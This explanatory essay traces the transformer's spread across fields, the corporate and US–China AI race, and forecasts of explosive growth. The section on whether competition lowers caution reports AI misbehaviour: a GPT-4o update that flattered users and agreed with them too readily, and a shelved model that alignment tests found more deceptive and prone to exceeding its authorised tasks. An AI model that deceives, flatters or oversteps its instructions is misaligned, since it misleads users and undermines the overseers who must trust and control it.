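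Scaling laws made it easier to justify very expensive projects. Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so instead of using trial and error at full size, they fit a curve to small runs and estimate the large run's result before paying for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats this use as central to the subject. The laws also suggested that a company could make progress by buying more chips and data, without waiting for a new idea.

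Loss fell predictably as compute grew, but slowly. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. The spending still looked worthwhile because moderate reductions in loss had gone together with large gains in usefulness, as between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But the formulas predict only the loss, so nobody could use them to predict which abilities a larger model would have.

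### Images, proteins, speech and robots

Transformers process sequences of vectors, and almost any kind of data can be put in that form. Images were difficult because treating every pixel as a vector makes the sequence very long. A small 224-by-224 picture has about 50,000 pixels, and attention between all of them would involve 2.5 billion pairs. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into 196 square patches and treated each one as a token, which left fewer than 40,000 pairs. The rest of their Vision Transformer was so close to the standard design that they could reuse language-model software with hardly any changes.

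Convolutional networks had led image recognition for most of a decade. On ImageNet, the standard test of classifying photographs, the largest Vision Transformer scored 88.55 per cent after pretraining on 300 million labelled images. A large convolutional network pretrained on the same images had scored 87.54 with about four times as much computing time. The best earlier system of any kind had reached 88.5, so the Vision Transformer barely improved accuracy, and its main advance was the reduction in computing time. In a more controlled comparison, transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the compute that convolutional networks used to reach the same performance.

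The transformers needed all those images, however. When pretrained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, they did worse than the convolutional networks. A convolution has useful assumptions built in, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that a cat looks much the same anywhere in the picture. A transformer has to learn these things from data.

Convolutional networks, the older design, also closed much of the gap with transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernised convolutional network that competed well with the best vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on some four billion images. The networks matched the reported results of Vision Transformers with similar compute, and the best reached 90.4 per cent on ImageNet. The transformer's popularity in vision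 therefore cannot be due to unmatched accuracy. Part of its appeal is that vision researchers can share code, chips and trained models with language researchers. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) still compares convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two for a task that combines outlining trees with judging distance.

The amount of computation a full transformer needs is still a reason to avoid using one on small devices, but even there, pretrained transformers are now a common starting point. In *Active Vision Transformers*, Fry, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted one to run on a phone by processing only part of each picture in detail, which cut the computation by up to a factor of ten.

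In protein research the gain in accuracy was far larger. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a convolutional network to predict the distances between amino acids, as the review *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes. Jumper, Evans and colleagues rebuilt the system around attention for AlphaFold 2, which they describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). AlphaFold 2 compares the protein with related ones from other species, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. In a blind test on newly discovered structures in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Demis Hassabis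 and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold 2's success can be credited only partly to the transformer. One of its central parts keeps the estimated relations between amino acids geometrically consistent, using either attention or another operation that needs less computation. Jumper and colleagues found that either method alone gave accurate structures and that combining them worked better. The system also relies on a lot of specialist knowledge about proteins. Its training did borrow from language models, since it included restoring hidden entries in a table of related proteins, much as BERT restores hidden words.

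Transformers spread to other fields in a similar way. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper (2022) was a transformer trained on 680,000 hours of audio. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) applies the scaling formulas to models that learn from speech instead of text. Most image generators start with random noise and remove it step by step. The network that removes the noise was usually convolutional at first, but in 2022 researchers began replacing it with a transformer that works on patches. OpenAI's video generator Sora, announced in 2024, used patches that extend through time as well as space. In robotics, Google's RT-2 (2023) represented the movements of a robot arm as tokens, so that a model already trained on web text and images could learn to produce them.

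Recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on social networks and in shops, long developed separately from other branches of machine learning. Ian Barber (2026) recalls in *LLMs are complicated now* that this was the case at Meta in 2022 and 2023, when their basic design had lasted for most of a decade.

### From text predictors to assistants and agents

GPT-3 was only a base model, so it did not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI's solution in early 2022 was to train it further on human feedback. After the model had learned from examples of good answers, contractors ranked several of its own answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

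*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another, for example, has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT applied the same approach to conversation later in 2022.

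Mixture-of-experts layers let developers add parameters to a model without adding much arithmetic. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small additional network picks a few of them for each token. The *N* in 6*ND* then counts only the parameters in use. Hoffmann and colleagues had already listed models of this kind with more than a trillion parameters, but they also cited evidence that the benefit shrank as models grew. Developers still adopted the design widely. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion of them for each token.

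The next improvement came from letting models write more before they answer. A later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes experiments from 2022 in which language models solved more problems when the prompt included worked solutions, or just the words "Let's think step by step". One reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for further calculations.

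The reasoning models released from 2024 learned to do this well by training on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. The model makes many attempts at each problem. In one common version, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and training subtracts the average from each score. If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then gets +0.75, which makes its tokens more probable, and each wrong one gets −0.25, which makes its tokens less probable. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because training reinforces whatever steps tended to lead to correct answers. DeepSeek published its method in January 2025 and reported that this training had raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

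Agents extend the same process to actions. The model writes a command, and an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Software suits this kind of training because a program can run a project's tests to check whether the agent's changes work. All of these systems still start from a network trained to predict the next token.

### A turning point in the field

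Machine learning changed between 2016 and 2026 in the ways that matter for this sense of "turning point". Researchers starting on a new language problem now usually begin with a transformer, often one that someone else has already trained, and researchers in vision and biology often do the same. Methods also move between fields much more easily. For example, the Vision Transformer used software written for language models, and AlphaFold 2 used a training task developed for them.

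Training the leading models also came to require many more chips. Chinchilla took roughly 25,000 times as much compute as the larger translation model of 2017. A participant at a workshop on GPT-3, summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), compared such projects to particle accelerators, which need large teams with many different skills. But pretrained models made it cheaper to build a useful system for a single task. As a result, a few organisations can train the leading models, and many more adapt them.

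Shared tools may also have narrowed research. Barber points out that engineers have tuned the standard forms of attention so thoroughly that a new variant may run ten times slower because nobody has written efficient code for it. Researchers then have to do much of that optimisation before they can tell whether the idea is any good, which favours ideas close to the existing design. Convolutional networks offer similar evidence, since they looked outdated until a few teams gave them modern training and large budgets. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many good alternatives went untested. Designs within the transformer family also vary widely. Barber lists compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window attention among the forms in current models, and some of these models mix attention with recurrent layers.

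The evidence for a turning point in the field is therefore strong, but it does not show that the transformer alone caused it. In the GPT-1 experiment, pretraining mattered more than the choice of network, and later growth depended on a great deal of money and computing power.

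## How the race among companies and states works

Most of the money and computing power behind the largest transformers comes from companies competing with one another. Three American companies lead: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes GPT), and Google (whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini). *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) calls the frontier a race between these three. Benaich invests in AI companies, but independent rankings also support this view.

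Spending heavily does not guarantee a company a place among the leaders. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, carried out the largest training run Epoch AI has recorded and built the Colossus 2 data centre, but it was not a leader in late 2026. Meta, which spends more than most countries' research budgets, was somewhat closer to the leaders.

Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has many more serious competitors. Large technology companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have their own models, as do younger firms such as Moonshot AI. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026.

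### How close the competitors are

The lead in the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, changed hands twice in three weeks. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google took the lead in the first week of November with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was back in front with Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI was second, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

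The order also depends on the test. Five companies, including Meta and Moonshot, had the best score on at least one of the nine tests in the October index. On Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in mid-November and Meta the fourth, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese site IT之家. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd, with 1488 points to the leader's 1527. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the leader's answer to Kimi K3's in about 56 per cent of direct comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400))).

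*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones in time, which rankings do not show. It counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has fluctuated without closing. On the day of release, it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

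Other estimates vary. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions may leak into its training data.

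Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern in October, when it revised its index so that 60 per cent of it relied on private questions or hidden answers. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one, although the new version also covered different tasks. Eight months is therefore probably a better estimate than three of how far such a model would lag on unfamiliar work.

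Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that most of the open-weight models that attract attention now come from China, whereas they used to come from Meta. According to Epoch AI, China's best models, open or closed, have trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap in scores at around 3 per cent, but converting that into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. All these figures compare released models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

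### Copying a published design

Leads are short partly because the main ideas, including the transformer and the scaling laws, are public. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calculates that DeepSeek V3 had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Companies have responded by publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, and gave competition as one of its reasons. But secrecy has limits, because researchers change jobs and companies sell access to their models. A competitor can ask a leading model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This takes much less computation than discovering good answers through reinforcement learning. Just knowing that something works also helps, since a competitor can skip many of the experiments that failed.

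American companies are now trying to stop distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers in November 2026 as under pressure from both the US government and their American rivals.

### Capital, revenue and stock listings

A company can copy a design, but it still needs chips, and under the scaling laws each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. With their annual results in early 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Together that is about $500 billion, up from just under $300 billion in 2025. Some of it pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

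OpenAI and Anthropic cannot pay for computing power on this scale out of profits. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion a year before. Its spending commitments far exceeded its revenue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025, and CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion that same month, when it raised $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion, 27 times that revenue.

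Companies that depend on investors have a strong reason to keep releasing models, because a new model at the top of the rankings is the clearest evidence of progress that outsiders can see. Stock markets add to the pressure. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and MiniMax's share price roughly doubled on the first day. Anthropic was preparing to list by November. A competitor's release can also lower share prices. Gul recalls that DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 erased $1 trillion from the value of American technology stocks.

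### The bubble argument

Many investors and economists suspect that this spending is a bubble, based on expectations of profit that will not come true. If $500 billion of equipment lasts five years, its owners must earn $100 billion a year from it, after running costs, to get their money back. Each further year of spending at that rate adds another $100 billion to the amount they must earn each year. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $34 billion. The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing power, and expected it to fall $800 billion short.

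Competition makes the target harder to reach. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra, even though the new model was better. In October OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index at about an eighth of the cost per task. Customers gain from this, but a company whose lead lasts a few weeks cannot charge high prices for long. Some of the demand is also circular. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, which spends heavily on computing that runs on Nvidia's chips.

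The usual reply is that demand is real and growing very quickly. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in a year, and two more years of such growth would make a forecast that looked absurd in 2025 look ordinary. The biggest spenders are also highly profitable, unlike many of the telecoms firms that borrowed to lay cable in the late 1990s. Alphabet and Meta also use AI in their search and advertising businesses, so the equipment earns more than the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests.

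This reply works better for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, whose large profits can carry them through several years of overspending, than for the specialised AI companies, which depend on new investment and might not survive one bad year. Even a crash would not settle whether AI is a turning point. Investors in Britain's railways lost heavily in the 1840s, but the railways went on to transform the economy. A crash in AI would leave less behind, however, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while railway track lasts for decades.

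### Where the eight authors went

Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs. "Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, and all of them had left Google by the end of 2023. Illia Polosukhin left in 2017 and co-founded NEAR, now a blockchain company. Aidan Gomez, an intern when the paper came out, co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Jakob Uszkoreit started Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar founded two companies together, Adept and Essential AI, before Parmar joined Anthropic. Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its reasoning models.

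Noam Shazeer's career shows how much companies will pay for a leading researcher. At Google, he and a colleague built a chatbot called Meena, which the company refused to release. The two left in 2021 to found Character.AI. In 2024, Google brought Shazeer back as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology, and made him one of the leaders of Gemini. In June 2026, he announced that he was moving to OpenAI.

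Three of the eight have therefore worked for Google's two main competitors. Non-disclosure agreements can protect a company's code and data, but researchers who leave still remember which experiments failed. Google's caution over Meena also led two researchers to leave and did not stop OpenAI from releasing its own chatbot.

### The expectation that the winner takes most

Investors accept these costs partly because many expect one or two companies to earn most of the profits. One reason is that a company with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales. Another is that AI may speed up AI research, which could widen a small lead. In 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

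That has not happened so far, at least among the top three. They were a few points apart in November 2026, and customers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. The prediction seems more accurate for smaller companies, few of which can still afford to train a leading model. But the belief affects behaviour whether or not it is true. A company that expects the race to be decided within a few years will spend more and find delays harder to justify than one that expects to compete for decades.

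### The United States and China

Governments compete over AI because it matters for weapons, intelligence and economic power. The United States competes mainly by restricting the sale of advanced chips, which it can do because Nvidia and other American companies design nearly all of the best ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has changed them repeatedly since.

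The United States has loosened its export controls as well as tightened them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. To get a licence, a seller has to show that exports will not delay American orders, an independent laboratory has to test the chips, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the number sold to American customers.

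According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China. But the rules had long let Chinese companies rent someone else's chips, in a Malaysian data centre for example, and use them over the internet.

BIS acted against this on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or a few other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048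 chips with about the same rating, so the rule covers projects much smaller than today's leading ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

Moonshot may be among the companies most affected. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months. That would be only slightly more than the gap CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

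It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked. China has stayed behind, as supporters of the controls would expect, but by no more than about a year. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot show what the gap would have been without them. Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Gul's report that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese hardware is some evidence for this.

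DeepSeek did more than any other company to change American views of this rivalry. It reported that the final training run for V3 had cost about $5.6 million in chip time, excluding staff, earlier experiments and buying the chips. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's first, and let anyone download it. By October 2026 DeepSeek was one of several strong Chinese developers. Its V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a model from Z.ai and well below Moonshot's 46.

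Chinese policy documents describe a somewhat different goal from a race to AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on adoption, and calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By contrast, the American announcement of the November rule uses BIS's new term, "super intelligence (SI) chips" (BIS, 2026). Chinese companies also pursue AGI, however, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named it as the company's goal.

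### Whether competition lowers caution

A company that delays a model to make it safer loses sales and perhaps investors, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Competition should therefore push companies to release models too early, and some cases fit this pattern. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* later reported that the company had pressed its safety staff to finish their main tests in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

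In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to the same model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of the company's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because trial users liked it. That month it also revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

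Two cases from 2026 point the other way. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November and took second place on the Artificial Analysis index, so the delay seems to have done it little harm. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses would want an agent that deceived them or exceeded its instructions.

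Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because the model's main danger was to people who were not customers. In April 2026 the company judged that the model was too good at hacking to go on general sale. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company had given up about two months of general sales, which its lead made easier to afford, and the restriction also brought it a lot of publicity.

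These cases suggest that competition weakens caution without eliminating it. However, they are not a fair sample, because companies have good reason to publicise the models they hold back, while outsiders usually hear about rushed tests only when an employee talks to a journalist.

AI experts regard the problem as serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. From a list of 24 risks, experts rated those in their own fields. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, averaged 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the two other highest-rated risks. On average, the experts put the chance that it would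 cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6), assuming companies and governments carried on as they were.

The definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses of more than $100 billion and severe damage to democracy or privacy, so 16.6 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. The numbers are also averages of people's beliefs, and nobody has been able to check them against a record of similar events.

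When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent, and their estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons, fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent. Many of the experts evidently thought that better rules would reduce the pressure to rush, although they did not have to specify which rules.

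## The case that this is a break in history

Many of the people who build and fund the leading models expect AI to change history as much as farming or industry did. The argument for this is older than the transformer. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and that one could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

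Good could only guess at how anyone would build the machine. His successors think they can see a route, and their case has four premises:

1. AI's abilities rise predictably with computing power and better methods.
2. If the trend continues, AI will be able to do most cognitive work.
3. Developers can copy such AI and run it in large numbers, so population no longer limits the labour that produces ideas.
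4. This raises the rate of progress itself.

Premises 1 and 2 lead only as far as AGI. Someone could accept both and still expect its effects to resemble those of electricity.

### From computing power to AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest argument based on computing power in "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" (June 2024). He estimated that training compute was growing about 3.2-fold a year and that better algorithms had the same effect as a further 3.2-fold increase. Together, these would multiply effective compute by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschool child and GPT-4 (2023) to a clever high-school student. He thought another jump of that size was likely by 2027 and would produce models that could do an AI researcher's job.

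One weakness in this case is that scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its abilities. The text and money behind the trend are also finite. Aschenbrenner accepted that spending could not keep multiplying much beyond 2030, and concluded that AGI would probably either arrive by about then or take much longer. Believers point out that whenever one source of improvement in abilities slowed, developers found another, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This fairly describes the years since 2019, but no known formula guarantees that it will continue.

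AI could keep scoring higher on tests and still be unable to do most cognitive work, because tests favour tasks that are short and easy to mark, and many jobs are full of tasks that are neither. The usual reply is that AI could set off Good's explosion even if it couldn't do some jobs, such as running a primary school. Karnofsky's argument requires only what he calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Aschenbrenner's requires only AI that can do AI research, which happens mostly on computers and consists of reading papers, having ideas, writing code and running experiments.

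The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how quickly this might happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote it with four co-authors. In 2027, a fictional American company builds an AI that can outperform the best human programmers. Within months it has one that outperforms the best AI researchers, and before the end of the year it has a superintelligence.

### A workforce that can be copied

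It takes two decades or more to raise and train a scientist, but a company can copy a program as soon as it has a chip to run it on. The chips that train a model can also run many copies of it afterwards. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took, over 100 days, or 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, the same chips could in principle generate 29 million tokens a second. That is enough for 2.9 million copies, each generating ten tokens a second, which is faster than people speak. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real number might be a tenth of that. UNESCO counted just under 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018.

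Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called such a workforce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). Sceptics object that millions of copies of one model would have the same blind spots, so they would be worth much less than millions of scientists with different backgrounds. Amodei suggests that developers could train groups of copies to specialise in different tasks. Even if each extra copy contributed little, adding more would be cheap.

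### Growth in the very long run

Whether all this labour would speed up progress depends partly on how one reads economic history. In *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that for most of history, more food fed more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food. In his illustration, eight people each have an idea that raises the food supply by half. Together their ideas multiply it by 1.5⁸, or about 26, so there is enough food for 205 people, who have 205 ideas in the next round.

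Growth of this kind is faster than exponential, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years and every later one takes half as long as its predecessor, the total time for any number of doublings is less than 2,000 years:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000

On paper, output becomes infinite at that date. In reality something would run out first, but growth could become extremely fast before it did.

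Estimates of past output roughly fit this pattern. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson put the doubling time of the human economy at about 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 900 years after farming spread and 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became nearly 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another break of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve to world output since 10,000 BC. His median date for infinite output was 2047. He took this as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast.

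This evidence has two serious problems. The figures for early periods are little more than guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income. The acceleration also stopped. World growth was about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has been nearer 3 per cent this century. Karnofsky attributes the slowdown to a break in the loop a couple of centuries ago, when people began to respond to greater wealth by living better instead of having more children. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this is why he does not expect the historical curve to resume by default. AI could close the loop again, because more resources would buy more chips to run more AIs, which would produce more ideas. The long-run data therefore suggest only what may happen if the number of minds can again grow with output, and are not evidence that AI will make that possible.

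Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. At a growth rate *g*, the doubling time is

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

which is 23.4 years at 3 per cent and 2.6 years at 30 per cent. Over 25 years, an economy growing at 3 per cent roughly doubles, while one growing at 30 per cent becomes about 700 times larger. Aschenbrenner thought that growth of 30 per cent or more was possible by the end of this decade, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as adding "quite possibly multiple doublings a year".

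Economists' main objection is that the slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work in a science a hundred times faster, but the remaining tenth, such as waiting for cells to grow, takes as long as before. The work then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original time, so the science advances only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster. Amodei largely accepts this. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which is also a factor of about ten. Others reply that AI would find ways around the slow steps, for example by building robots or replacing experiments with simulations. Davidson has since studied when automating AI research alone would produce explosive growth, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the conditions he found as demanding.

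Some people think AI will be a break in history even without explosive growth. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but argues that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one, because AI emulates thinking and previous technologies only gave people better tools for acting on their thoughts.

### What forecasters expect

The people who developed these arguments are not independent of one another. Karnofsky names Amodei as one of his main influences in his acknowledgements on Cold Takes, and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Davidson and Roodman worked at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. Surveys give a better idea of how widely other experts share their expectations.

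*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a smaller panel that includes economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. The table compares these two sources with the forecasting site Metaculus and two people who co-wrote "AI 2027". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) quotes the Metaculus forecast, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two co-writers' changing views.

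| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| January 2026 | Eli Lifland | The same | January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
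| February 2026 | Metaculus users | AGI | 2033 | *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI beats strong professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Some of the spread comes from the definitions, and some from the wording of the questions. The halfway point was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues gave researchers a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they gave a year and asked for a probability. Researchers also expected machines to be capable of every occupation only by 2116, some seventy years after they could do every task, although the two events are nearly the same. The expert panel's date of 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance, by the panel's own estimate, that AGI would not arrive this century. Including that chance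 would move the halfway point to roughly the late 2050s.

The panel also considered how important AI would be by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 per cent that it would rank with agriculture and 11 per cent that it would rank with the rise of humans. They thought a break in history, the last two combined, about as likely as a turning point in the economy alone. The median researcher surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave the feedback argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

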